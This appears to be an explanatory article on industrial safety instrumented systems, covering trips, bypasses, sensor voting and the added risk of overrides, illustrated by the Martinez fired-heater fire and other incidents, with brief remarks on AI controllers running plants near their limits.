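# Overriding automatic safety systems: uptime, safety margins and AI control of industrial plants

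## Automatic protection, trips and overrides

Refineries, chemical works and gas platforms handle materials that can burn, explode or poison people when temperature, pressure or flow strays too far. Most of these plants have automatic equipment that stops the process before it becomes dangerous, which engineers call a trip. A trip protects people and machinery, but it also halts production, sometimes for days, and it can happen when there is no danger. Designers therefore have a reason to make the equipment less likely to trip, and operators have a reason to switch it off. An override, also called a bypass, inhibit or defeat, is any deliberate act that prevents a protective function from working. The conflict between safety and production arises whether human operators or an AI system runs the plant.

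### One hazard and its layers of protection

In a gas-fired furnace, which refineries call a fired heater, oil or gas flows through metal tubes while burners heat the tubes from outside. The moving fluid carries the heat away. If a pump stops or somebody closes the wrong valve, the burners keep burning and the tube wall gets hotter until the metal weakens, bulges and bursts, spilling the oil or gas into the flames.

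A tube burst in this way on 19 November 2023 at a renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025). The tubes normally ran at up to 780 °F and had a design limit of 1,120 °F. A minute before the rupture, two sensors on the metal read above 1,700 °F. The fire gave a worker third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of his body.

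Four layers of protection stand between a loss of flow and that outcome. In routine operation, the basic process control system measures the flow, compares it with a target and moves a valve to correct the difference. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes in *Functional safety* that companies normally design these systems to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents. They still improve safety, because steady control keeps the furnace away from its limits.

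When control fails, an alarm calls an operator. Designers usually assume that this alarm comes early enough for the operator to save production, and that the trip acts only if the operator does not, according to Foord in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*. Operators are a fairly weak layer of protection. In its guidance on control systems, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. It accepts a rate of one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. A wrong or late response can also start an incident, as Modi points out in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026).

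The operators at Martinez responded to the alarms by sending more diesel towards the furnace, drawing in more air and lowering the feed temperature. Then they asked a colleague to turn off individual burners by hand, so he was beside the furnace when the tube burst. They could have shut the whole furnace down from the control room, but none of the alarms required it, and company policy was to troubleshoot in response.

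The operator is backed up by the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit. On this furnace, it cut the fuel to all the burners, leaving only the small pilot flames, if the measured flow fell below a minimum. A single automatic rule like this is called an interlock. *Prevention of Tube Rupture*, by the consultancy Becht, states the principle as "No flow = No Fire" and gives the example of a furnace that heats oil and hydrogen together. Loss of either one turns the burners down to a minimum or to pilots, and loss of both puts the fires out. The fuel has to be cut quickly. *Estimating Fired Heater Coils Safety Time using Transient Analysis* (Ahamad, Thakur and colleagues, 2017) calls the time available to do this the safety time and treats estimating it as a separate design task.

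Relief and containment are the last protections. Relief valves open when pressure gets too high, and blowdown valves empty equipment to a flare that burns the gas off. A relief valve does little to protect an overheated tube. The Martinez tubes had a design pressure of 975 pounds per square inch, but one burst at well under 700 because the metal had lost its strength. The tube wall was the containment, so containment failed when it burst. Operators began an emergency shutdown within a minute, but fire damage held the fuel valve open until somebody closed the unit's main gas supply.

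The low-flow trip did not activate that night, although nobody had overridden it. A hand valve on start-up piping was open when it should have been shut, and most of the diesel left the line there, between the flow meter and the furnace. The meter therefore showed adequate flow while the furnace tubes received too little.

### Sensor, logic and final element

Every instrumented trip has three parts. A sensor measures the process, logic compares the reading with a set limit (the trip point), and a final element, usually a valve or a switch, carries out the physical action. If any part fails, the trip fails. HSE says the final element is often the least reliable part.

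Engineers try to arrange the chain so that its own failures stop the plant. Electric current or compressed air holds the fuel valve open against a spring. To trip the furnace, the logic cuts the supply and the spring closes the valve. A power cut, a severed cable or a burst air line has the same result. This arrangement is called "de-energise to trip", and it is what "fail-safe" most commonly means in a process plant.

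A drawback of automatic protection is that it can trip when nothing dangerous is happening, which engineers call a spurious trip. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* uses "safe" for failures that can shut the plant down needlessly and "dangerous" for failures that may stop the system from working when it is needed. Many dangerous failures are hidden, so plants test the equipment at intervals to find them.

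Some protective actions cannot fail safe in this way. Emergency cooling and injecting a chemical to stop a runaway reaction both need a running pump. For these actions, HSE counts the power supply as part of the protective system. Foord cites the 2009 accident at the Sayano–Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Russia, where the gates that should have cut off the water to the turbines needed power to close. When the power failed, the gates stayed open and 75 people drowned.

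Plants also keep protection separate from control. If both used the same flow meter and it stuck at a high reading, the controller would close the valve to reduce the flow, starving the tubes, and the trip would not activate. Power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures also have to be separate, since a mistake in any of these can disable both systems at once.

### Demands and the chance of failure

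A demand occurs when the process reaches a state that requires the protective system to act. For the furnace, this is a fall in flow below the minimum. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that the protective function fails to act when it is needed. Despite its name, the PFD describes the equipment at any given moment, whether or not a demand occurs, as Vatn (2022) explains in the university lecture notes *TPK4120*. A PFD of 0.005 means that the function is out of action for 0.5% of the time on average, or about 44 hours a year, usually without anyone knowing when.

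The standard IEC 61508 sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions needed no more than about once a year, SIL 1 covers probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 covers 0.01 to 0.001, and each further level is ten times stricter. HSE says in its guide for inspectors of offshore installations that most protective functions on a process plant are SIL 1 or SIL 2, and that inspectors are very unlikely to meet a SIL 4.

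The basic relation is a multiplication:

dangerous events per year = demands per year × PFD

If the furnace loses flow once in ten years and the trip has a PFD of 0.005, the furnace overheats an average of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. This demand rate is not pessimistic. The lowest rate of dangerous failure that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system is 0.00001 an hour, or about 0.09 a year.

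Both factors count equally. If a plant is run so that the flow collapses twice as often, its accident rate doubles, even if nobody has touched the trip. The relation also holds only if whatever causes the demand does not stop the trip from working. This condition was not met at Martinez, where the trip's chance of failure was effectively 1 for flow lost downstream of the meter, however good the hardware.

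### The forms an override takes

HSE distinguishes between input overrides, which act on a sensor, output overrides, which act in the logic or at the final element, and inter-trip overrides, which disable the shutdown function itself. It asks for special care with output and inter-trip overrides. In the furnace, for example, ignoring one flow meter disables only the trip that relies on it, but blocking the fuel valve open stops every trip from cutting the fuel, including those for loss of flame and high temperature.

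| Form | What somebody does | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance bypass | Tells the logic to ignore a sensor during a test or repair | With approval, a time limit and other protection in place |
| Start-up bypass | Suspends a trip whose condition start-up always produces | Until the process reaches its normal state |
| Forced signal | Fixes a value in the software so that a sensor appears healthy | During approved testing or commissioning |
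| Jumper wire | Bridges a contact so that the circuit stays live | As for a forced signal, but the control room may have no sign of it |
| Moved trip point | Changes the limit at which the trip acts | After a recorded engineering review |
| Silenced alarm | Suppresses a warning so that it no longer sounds | On equipment that is out of service |
| Manual takeover | Switches an automatic controller or sequence to hand operation | When start-up requires it or the controller has failed |

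Few of these acts are wrong in themselves. A technician cannot safely test a live trip on a running plant without a bypass. Whether an override is legitimate or reckless depends mostly on whether a competent person has assessed it, whether the control room knows about it and whether it ends. A common problem is that people forget to remove a legitimate override. Foord describes a plant where liquefied natural gas at −160 °C had leaked into ordinary steel pipe, which can turn brittle and crack at such temperatures. A low-temperature trip should have prevented this, but somebody had recently tested it and left it in the test position. The leak was found just in time.

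Start-up is the stage that most often needs an override, because a trip designed for normal running can activate during an ordinary start-up step. The Martinez unit warmed up on hydrogen alone before any diesel entered, so a trip based only on diesel flow would have kept the burners off permanently. Another interlock caused the opposite problem later in the sequence. It was meant to shut the furnace down when the hydrogen start-up line showed zero flow, but that line is supposed to be empty in normal running. The CSB found this interlock disabled, probably for that reason. Had it been active, it would have stopped the furnace on the night of the fire.

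The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) recommends using a timer to keep a start-up bypass from staying on longer than needed. Its bulletin *An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025) was prompted by a 2017 furnace fire at an Esso refinery in the Netherlands. Designers can also build the start-up exception into the trip logic. In a question-and-answer session of AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, one company described a flame-loss trip that arms itself only once more than half of the burners are lit, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. Some safeguards, however, should not be bypassed even during start-up. Before lighting a furnace, operators must wait for a timed purge that clears unburnt gas from the firebox, and AIChE attributes many explosions and deaths to bypassing the purge timer.

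Manual takeover can also improve safety. *General Safety Measures*, a British schedule of workplace rules, requires a manual override that lets competent employees shut down an automatic process that has deviated from its intended conditions. This override stops the process, whereas holding off a trip keeps it running. The rule also requires that using the override not compromise safety.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

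The proviso is there because a process plant has no single stop button that is always safe to press. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running systems, contrasts the simple stop of an escalator with the "sequenced" shutdown of a process plant. The reactor in the Martinez unit, for example, gives off heat in normal running and relies on circulating diesel and hydrogen to carry that heat away. Cutting the burners is safe, but cutting the circulation at the same moment could leave a hot reactor without cooling. Some flare systems cannot take the contents of every vessel at once, so HSE expects operators to stagger the blowdown. If the flare pipework has ruptured, it may be safer to shut down and keep the gas where it is.

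After a trip, operators have to restart the plant. The CSB, in a digest on start-ups and shutdowns, cites an industry finding that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* reports a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil, which found that half of all process safety incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. But AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) found that only three of the 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened while continuous equipment was starting up, though those three killed 22 people. The CSB's cases are few and unusually severe, so they are a poor guide to the overall share. Start-ups are more dangerous because valves can be in the wrong position, crews have little practice at the task and have worked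 long hours during the shutdown, and there is pressure to get production back.

A false trip can therefore lead to an accident. In August 2022 a faulty pressure transmitter shut down a compressor at a refinery in Texas City, which left a furnace idle for about 12 hours, according to *Does Your Low Flow Trip of Fired Heaters Take Care of All* (2025). The restart required flow through all four of the furnace's tube passes, but not all of them had it. The fire that followed caused an estimated $10 million of damage.

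Restarts also preceded the Martinez accident. A fire elsewhere in the unit forced a shutdown on 11 November, and the crew resumed four days later without formally checking the valve positions, so the open valve went unnoticed. On the last evening, a flame-loss trip stopped the furnace at about 10:45. After the purge, the crew lit a different set of burners, two of which had plates covering their air intakes. Because they were short of air, those two burners probably sent unburnt fuel up to the upper tubes, where it caught fire.

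### Availability and safety margin

Plant managers try to maintain both availability and safety margin. Availability, or uptime, is the share of time a plant is able to produce. Safety margin is the distance between a plant's operating conditions and the limit at which harm can begin. The Martinez tubes normally ran at no more than 780 °F and had a design limit of 1,120 °F, so their normal margin was at least 340 °F.

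Over a long enough period, the goals of uptime and safety are largely compatible. The burst tube kept the unit out of production for about a year and caused some $350 million in property damage, far more than most trips could. Fewer false trips mean more production and fewer restarts. Steadier control lowers the demand rate and wastes less product.

Production and safety conflict when more output means hotter tubes, most sharply after an alarm has sounded. Shutting down then certainly loses production, while an accident is only possible and the next adjustment might still prevent it. The Martinez crew spent about 50 minutes trying to cool the tubes with the burners lit. The CSB blamed the lack of any temperature limit that would have required them to shut down.

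## Choosing between missed trips and false trips in the design

While the alarms were sounding, the Martinez crew had to choose between stopping and carrying on. Designers make much the same choice years earlier, when they decide how readily a trip should act. Many measures that reduce missed trips increase false trips. Designers adjust the balance mainly through how many sensors they install, how many must agree before the plant stops, and where they set the trip point.

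### Voting among sensors

Suppose a furnace's low-flow trip relies on a single flow meter. If the meter sticks at a normal reading, the trip misses a loss of flow. If the meter breaks and reads zero, the trip shuts the furnace down unnecessarily. Adding a second meter solves only one of these problems. If either meter can trip the furnace alone, the trip still works when one meter sticks, but there are now two meters that can cause a false trip. If both meters must read low to trip the furnace, one broken meter can't cause a false trip, but one stuck meter can still keep the furnace running after it loses flow.

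Engineers call this voting, and they describe it by how many of the installed sensors must signal a trip. A single sensor is one-out-of-one, or 1oo1. A pair is 1oo2 if either sensor is enough and 2oo2 if both are needed. A group of three in which any two are enough is 2oo3.

In *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, the consultancy Kenexis compares the sensors to switches in an electrical circuit that keeps the plant running. A 1oo2 pair is wired in series, so opening either switch cuts the current and trips the plant. If one switch welds shut, the other can still trip the plant, but a broken wire at either switch causes a false trip. A 2oo2 pair is wired in parallel, so current flows until both switches open. The plant keeps running if a wire breaks at one switch, but a single welded switch prevents a trip. The 2oo3 circuit combines series and parallel switches and tolerates one failure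 of either kind.

*Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by the Norwegian reliability researchers Lundteigen and Rausand, sets out the general rule. A group of N sensors that needs M votes to trip can still do so after up to N − M sensors have failed dangerously. It also keeps the plant running when up to M − 1 sensors falsely signal a trip. These two limits add up to N − 1, so each extra sensor lets the group tolerate one more failure, and the voting rule determines which kind.

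### Calculating both failure rates

Let λ be the yearly rate at which a sensor develops dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and let T be the number of years between tests. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by averaging over one test interval.

A sensor works just after a test, and the chance that it has failed a time t later is about λt. This chance rises steadily to λT by the next test, so its average, which is the PFD of a single sensor, is λT/2. A 1oo2 pair misses a demand only if both sensors have failed. The chance of that is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. A 2oo2 pair misses a demand if either sensor has failed, so its PFD is twice that of a single sensor, or λT. A 2oo3 group misses a demand if both sensors in any of its three pairs have failed, so its PFD is three times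 that of a 1oo2 pair, or (λT)².

False trips need a different calculation. Let s be the number of times a year a sensor fails and falsely signals a trip, and let R be the repair time in years. A single sensor causes s false trips a year, and a 1oo2 pair causes 2s. In a 2oo2 pair, one of the sensors fails 2s times a year, but the plant trips only if the other fails before the repair is finished. The chance of that is sR, so the pair causes 2s²R false trips a year. In a 2oo3 group, one of the three sensors fails 3s times a year, and the plant trips if either of the other two fails before the repair is finished. The chance of that is 2sR, so the group causes 3s × 2sR = 6s²R false trips a year.

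For example, a sensor might have λ = 0.02 a year and s = 0.05 a year, with an annual test and a 24-hour repair, so R is 24/8,760 of a year.

| Arrangement | PFD formula | PFD in the example | False-trip formula | False trips a year in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.1 |
| 2oo2 | λT | 0.02 | 2s²R | 0.000014 |
| 2oo3 | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²R | 0.000041 |

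Compared with a single sensor, the 1oo2 pair is 75 times less likely to miss a demand but causes twice as many false trips. The 2oo2 pair almost eliminates false trips but doubles the chance of missing a demand. The 2oo3 group is much better than a single sensor on both measures, although it is three times as likely as 1oo2 to miss a demand and causes three times as many false trips as 2oo2. Kenexis describes it as very popular where a plant needs SIL 2 or SIL 3 and cannot tolerate the false trips of a 1oo2 pair. For other functions, Kenexis recommends a single sensor whenever it can meet both targets, because it is the cheapest and easiest to maintain.

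The example's failure rates are realistic for some instruments. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) estimates rates from records collected at 54 oil and gas facilities, most of them Norwegian and offshore. Its estimates for level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is, are equivalent to λ = 0.017 and s = 0.037 a year. The rates are lower for flow transmitters, at 0.012 and 0.024, and much lower for pressure transmitters, at about 0.004 and 0.005.

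The repair time is a weaker assumption. The false-trip formulas contain R rather than T because people usually notice a sensor that is wrongly calling for a trip before the next test. The refining journal PTQ (2024) gives formulas that suit a plant where nobody notices and a failed sensor stays in place for half a test interval on average. With the same failure rates, the 2oo2 pair then causes 0.0023 false trips a year and the 2oo3 group 0.0067, which is more than 160 times as many as with a 24-hour repair. Most of the benefit of 2oo3 voting therefore depends on somebody responding when one sensor disagrees with the other two.

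### Failures with a shared cause

The formulas give an interval between false trips of about 73,000 years for the 2oo2 pair and 24,000 years for the 2oo3 group. No real plant achieves this, because the formulas assume that each sensor fails independently. Sensors on the same pipe share the weather, the fluid and often a technician. Engineers call a failure that affects several sensors at once a common-cause failure, and write β for the share of failures that are of this kind.

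Suppose β is 5%. The simplest model treats common-cause failures as those of one extra sensor whose failure makes the whole group fail. This sensor adds 0.05 × λT/2 = 0.0005 to the PFD of a 1oo2 or 2oo3 group, and 0.05 × s = 0.0025 false trips a year to a 2oo2 or 2oo3 group. The independent part shrinks slightly because it now covers only 95% of failures.

| Arrangement | PFD | Share from common causes | False trips a year | Share from common causes |
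|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 0.00062 | 81% | 0.1 | Not relevant: any one failure trips the plant |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | Not relevant: any one failure blocks the trip | 0.0025 | 99.5% |
| 2oo3 | 0.00086 | 58% | 0.0025 | 98.5% |

Common causes account for most of the PFD in both redundant groups that tolerate a dangerous failure, and for nearly all of the false trips in the 2oo2 and 2oo3 groups. The 2oo2 pair causes about 180 times as many false trips as the independent formula predicted. Adding a third identical sensor to the 1oo2 pair would barely improve its PFD, to about 0.0005, and the resulting 1oo3 group would cause 0.15 false trips a year. Testing twice a year also helps less than it seems to, because it cuts the independent part of the PFD to a quarter but the common-cause part only to a half.

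A β of 5% is probably too low. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested a β of 15% for process transmitters, where the industry's data handbook had used 6%, and concluded that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

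The causes they found were mundane. Dirt had clogged the tubing of three neighbouring pressure transmitters, and somebody had set the measuring range the wrong way round on another three. Nine level transmitters used a measuring principle that did not suit the vessel. The numbers varied so much between installations that 15% is best used as a starting point for a plant without its own data. In the worked example, a β of 15% raises the PFD to 0.0016 for the 1oo2 pair and 0.0018 for the 2oo3 group. Both sets of sensors drop from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 2 range, with the same hardware and tests.

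The simple model also understates the problem for 2oo3 groups, because any of three pairs of sensors can fail together. Ottermo and colleagues therefore give a 2oo3 group twice the common-cause failure rate of a 1oo2 pair. The rate is double rather than triple because their factors imply that half of the events that disable a given pair also disable the third sensor, and each of these events should be counted only once.

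Shared causes produce false trips as well as missed ones. In freezing weather on 15 February 2021, a nuclear reactor at the South Texas Project shut down automatically. According to the operator's statement, which Atomic Insights published in *South Texas Project Unit 1 tripped at 0537 on Feb 15, 2021*, cold had damaged pressure sensing lines and a false signal had tripped a feedwater pump. The US nuclear regulator's *Event Notification Report for February 15, 2021* (2021) records the loss of two feedwater pumps, followed by a reactor trip on low water level in the steam generators. The false pump trip had contributed to a real low water level, which placed a demand on a second protective system.

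The same β does not necessarily apply to both kinds of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a sticking valve actuator, which can prevent the valve from closing when it should but cannot make it close when it shouldn't. They also point to false demands, such as sunlight that a detector registers as fire, or a real flame from welding. Voting helps little if every detector in the group is exposed to the same flame.

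### A 2oo3 system that one controller tripped

Many modern sensors and controllers test themselves continuously, which reveals some failures that would otherwise stay hidden. The designer must decide how the system should respond when a self-test finds a dangerous fault. If it only raises an alarm, the plant keeps running with weaker protection until somebody repairs the fault. Tripping automatically is safer but causes more false trips. For a single level transmitter in SINTEF's data, tripping on every detected fault would roughly double the false-trip rate, from 4.2 to 8.6 per million hours.

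This choice explains an incident that at first seems to contradict the 2oo3 formula. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip*, by the reliability engineer Nguyen Khac Sau, describes a gas turbine generator with three safety controllers voting 2oo3. One began to fail, and over about ten minutes it overran its processing time, lost synchronisation with the other two and voted differently from them. Then its communication with the input and output modules timed out.

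The system classified this as a detected dangerous fault, and the controller disabled its outputs, as its manufacturer intended. That forced all the safety channels to their safe values. The log showed simultaneous fire, gas and emergency push-button signals, and the turbine tripped, although there was no fire or gas leak and nobody had pressed a button.

The 2oo3 formula counts a failed channel as one vote. Here the failure of one controller affected every channel, so it was effectively a common-cause failure. The repair time in the formula was also irrelevant, since no technician could have replaced the controller in ten minutes. Sau recommends treating synchronisation alarms as early warnings, which would help only if the fault developed slowly enough for someone to act.

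Sau calls the trip "an intended protective action, not a spurious malfunction". The controller did respond as designed, but nothing dangerous was happening in the turbine, so the trip was false under the usual definition. Lundteigen and Rausand include trips caused by detected faults when they calculate the false-trip rate. A company that records such events as successful protection will report fewer false trips than its operators experience.

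### Where to put the trip point

The designer must also choose the reading at which the trip acts. A trip point close to normal operation leaves more time before harm begins, but ordinary fluctuations will sometimes reach it. A trip point close to the limit causes fewer false trips but leaves less time for the fuel valve to close and the furnace to cool.

Consider a high-temperature trip on a furnace tube that, as at Martinez, normally runs at 780 °F and has a limit of 1,120 °F. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve centered on 780 °F with a standard deviation of 20 °F, the trip logic takes one independent reading a minute, and a loss of flow heats the tube by 20 °F a minute.

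| Trip point | Distance from normal | False trips from noise | Time left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 °F | 4 standard deviations | About 17 a year | 13 minutes |
| 880 °F | 5 standard deviations | One in 7 years | 12 minutes |
| 900 °F | 6 standard deviations | One in 1,900 years | 11 minutes |
| 1,060 °F | 14 standard deviations | Practically none | 3 minutes |

Raising the trip point from 860 °F to 900 °F delays the trip by two minutes and removes nearly all the false trips. Raising it further prevents almost no more of them, because sensor failure causes a false trip about once in 20 years wherever the trip point is set. Start-ups and changes of feed can also push the temperature well outside its usual range, more often than a bell curve would predict. A designer would therefore set the trip point higher than this calculation suggests, but the benefit of each further increase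 would still shrink quickly.

A short delay can have a similar effect. If the logic trips only after two successive readings above 860 °F, noise causes a false trip about once in 1,900 years, and the delay takes one minute instead of two. This works only if the readings are independent, because a temperature swing that lasts several minutes would produce both high readings and trip the furnace.

The choice becomes difficult when the plant runs close to its limit. If the same furnace normally ran at 1,000 °F, a trip point five standard deviations away would be at 1,100 °F and would leave one minute to act. Steadier control would ease the problem, but it would also let the company run the furnace hotter. With fluctuations half as large, the furnace could run at 1,050 °F with the same trip point, false-trip rate and time to act. This is part of the appeal of AI controllers that hold a plant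 near its limits. The company would then have used the whole improvement in control to raise production rather than to widen the safety margin.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved trip points that were too close to normal operation. Generators have protection that disconnects them from the grid when the voltage gets too high. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel that investigated found that some generators disconnected too early because their trip points were below the required limits. Some had no time delay to let a brief voltage spike pass. The grid's rules left little margin, since they allowed up to 435 kilovolts in transient conditions and required some generators to stay connected only up to that same figure. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists the disconnections among many interacting causes of the blackout, along with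 voltage oscillations and gaps in voltage control. The early trips show that a setting which protects one owner's equipment can harm everyone else on the network.

### How many false trips are acceptable

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, requires designers to specify a maximum false-trip rate for each protective function. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, the safety consultant Ye (2020) writes that engineers often ignore this requirement. They concentrate on the PFD because it determines the SIL, and many are unfamiliar with false-trip rates, which depend on what the standards call "safe" failures. Neither IEC 61511 nor the more general IEC 61508 gives a formula for the rate.

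Some of the formulas engineers can find elsewhere are unreliable. Ye identifies an error in one published by the automation society ISA, and *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* also reports weaknesses in the available formulas. Ye bases the claim about neglect on professional experience, not a survey, so it does not establish how common the neglect is.

The standard requires a number but does not tell designers how to weigh it against safety. One method is to choose the design with the lowest expected cost:

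expected cost per year = (false trips per year × cost of a false trip) + (demands per year × PFD × cost of an accident)

A full calculation also includes the cost of buying, testing and repairing the equipment. Suppose a false trip costs $500,000, a demand occurs once in ten years, and β is 5%. The cost of an accident is much harder to estimate. The two furnace fires described earlier caused about $10 million of damage in Texas City and $350 million in Martinez.

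| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost with a $10 million accident | Expected yearly cost with a $350 million accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $35,000 | $375,000 |
| 1oo2 | $51,000 | $72,000 |
| 2oo2 | $21,000 | $701,000 |
| 2oo3 | $2,000 | $31,000 |

The 2oo3 group is cheapest in both cases, before counting the price of the extra sensors. Of the other three arrangements, the 2oo2 pair is cheapest and the 1oo2 pair most expensive with the smaller accident, and the order reverses with the larger one. For a company that can install only two sensors, 1oo2 becomes the better choice when an accident costs more than about 50 times as much as a false trip. A plant's managers know fairly well what a day of lost production costs, but the choice also depends heavily on the cost of an accident that has never happened there, and they have much less evidence about that.

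The choice also depends on whose costs a company counts. The Martinez figure, for instance, leaves out the worker's burns. If a company expects to pay less than $25 million for an accident because injured people, neighbours or insurers will bear the rest, its calculation favours the 2oo2 pair, even if the total harm is many times greater. False trips can also harm outsiders, for example when a power station disconnects during a shortage, so a company's calculation can lead it to accept too many missed trips or too many false ones.

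Safety standards deal with this partly by treating accident risk separately from the cost of false trips. The company first decides how much risk reduction the hazard requires, which sets a SIL, and only then tries to reduce false trips among the designs that achieve it. If the function must reach SIL 2, a 2oo2 pair with a PFD of 0.02 is unacceptable however much production it saves. Torres-Echeverria (2009), in *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems*, also avoids reducing everything to one figure. His method searches for designs whose PFD, false-trip rate or lifetime cost can't be improved without making one of the other two worse. A person then chooses among them, which makes the value judgement explicit.

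A further weakness of the expected-cost rule, and of a SIL target, is that the PFD describes only the equipment and leaves out the chance that people will switch it off. Ye warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the function, temporarily or permanently. If they do, the false trips have not only interrupted production but also made the system more likely to miss the next real demand. In the example, bypassing the 1oo2 pair for just four days a year is enough to cancel the benefit of redundancy, because the pair is then more likely to miss a demand than a single sensor that operators leave in service.

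## How much risk an override adds and how plants limit it

While an override is in place, the protective function cannot act, so its PFD is 1. For the rest of the year the PFD depends on the equipment, as before. If operators override the function for a fraction f of the time, the average is:

effective PFD = (1 − f) × PFD + f

Suppose the furnace's low-flow trip has a PFD of 0.005 and operators override it for 88 hours a year, about 1% of the time. The effective PFD is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01, or about 0.015. This lowers the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1, even though the equipment and tests are unchanged.

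When f is small, the first term barely changes, so override time adds almost directly to the PFD. The most reliable equipment therefore tolerates the fewest hours of override.

| Function | PFD of the equipment | Yearly override that takes it out of its SIL |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.05 | 461 hours (19 days) |
| SIL 2 | 0.005 | 44 hours |
| SIL 3 | 0.0005 | 4.4 hours |

Bypassing a SIL 3 function for one long afternoon a year in effect reduces it to SIL 2. Good hardware alone does not keep each function at its required SIL throughout operation and maintenance, which is the aim of IEC 61511, according to Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance*.

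Only the hours when the hazard is present count towards f. For example, bypassing a furnace trip while the furnace is cold adds no risk. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), a guide from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), recommends designing safeguards so that crews can test them during planned shutdowns.

The risk is also concentrated in the hours of override, which a yearly average doesn't show. With a PFD of 0.005, one hour of override carries as much risk as 200 hours of normal running, and 88 hours of override carry as much as two years.

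### Overrides that coincide with danger

The formula assumes that a demand is no more likely during an override than at any other time. That is often wrong, because people tend to override trips during start-ups and while they look for faults, when the process is least settled. A better calculation uses two demand rates:

dangerous events per year = usual demand rate × (1 − f) × PFD + demand rate during overrides × f

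The furnace loses flow 0.1 times a year in normal operation. The table shows how 88 hours of override affect the accident rate under different assumptions.

| Situation | Dangerous events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Override, demands a tenth as frequent as usual | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |
| Override, demands as frequent as usual | 0.0015 | 670 years |
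| Override, demands ten times as frequent | 0.0105 | 95 years |

In the last row, the 88 hours account for about 95% of the year's risk. The factor of ten is an assumption. The CSB cites an industry finding that incidents are five times more frequent during start-up. A factor of five would give 0.0055 events a year, but this is only a rough guide because the finding is based on incidents rather than demands.

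The same number of override hours can therefore add 0.0001 or 0.01 events a year, depending on when the override happens. Halving the hours only halves the added risk, so moving an override to a quiet period may reduce risk much more than shortening it. CCPS advises caution about authorising bypasses while any part of the plant is unstable, and AIChE advises against combining bypasses with non-routine process changes.

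Overrides during fault-finding are a harder case because they may coincide with a real demand on the trip. An operator who sees the flow reading collapse may suspect the meter and bypass the trip while a technician investigates, even though the reading could be true. In the earlier example, a sensor falsely signalled a trip 0.05 times a year. If flow is really lost 0.1 times a year, a low reading would be genuine two times out of three. If the meter instead gives a false signal every month, an operator who assumes a fault and bypasses the trip will be right more than 99% of the time, but will also bypass it when flow is really lost.

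Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes the written rules for bypasses at Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Operators there may not assume that an instrument has failed, however unreliable it has been, until other signs confirm the failure. They may use a bypass during a process upset if they know the cause and have a well-practised remedy, but never if the cause is unknown.

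### Bypassing one sensor of three

Redundant sensors let a crew take one out of service without losing the whole function, but doing so changes how the group votes. Torres-Echeverria explains this with the same comparison to electrical switches. The designer decides whether a bypass holds the sensor's switch closed, so that it never votes to trip, or open, so that it always does. Holding one switch of a 2oo3 group closed makes the group 2oo2, because both remaining sensors must agree before the plant trips. Holding it open makes the group 1oo2, because a vote from either remaining sensor is then enough.

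With the earlier failure rates and 5% of failures from common causes, the 2oo3 group has a PFD of 0.00086. A one-day bypass has these effects:

| What the crew bypasses | What remains | PFD during the bypass | Addition to the year's average PFD | Chance of a false trip that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, held open | 1oo2 | 0.00062 | None | 1 in 3,650 |
| One sensor, held closed | 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 1 in 146,000 |
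| All three sensors | No protection | 1 | 0.0027 | None from these sensors |

Bypassing all three sensors for a day lowers the safety function from SIL 3 to SIL 2 for the year. Bypassing only one makes little difference. This is a strong argument for redundancy on equipment that crews must repair while the plant is running.

The choice between holding the sensor open and holding it closed starts to matter when the repair takes a long time. After 30 days, holding it closed has added about 0.0016 to the PFD, enough to lose SIL 3. Holding it open for the same period adds less than a 1% chance of a false trip. If a false trip costs $500,000, the expected cost is about $4,000.

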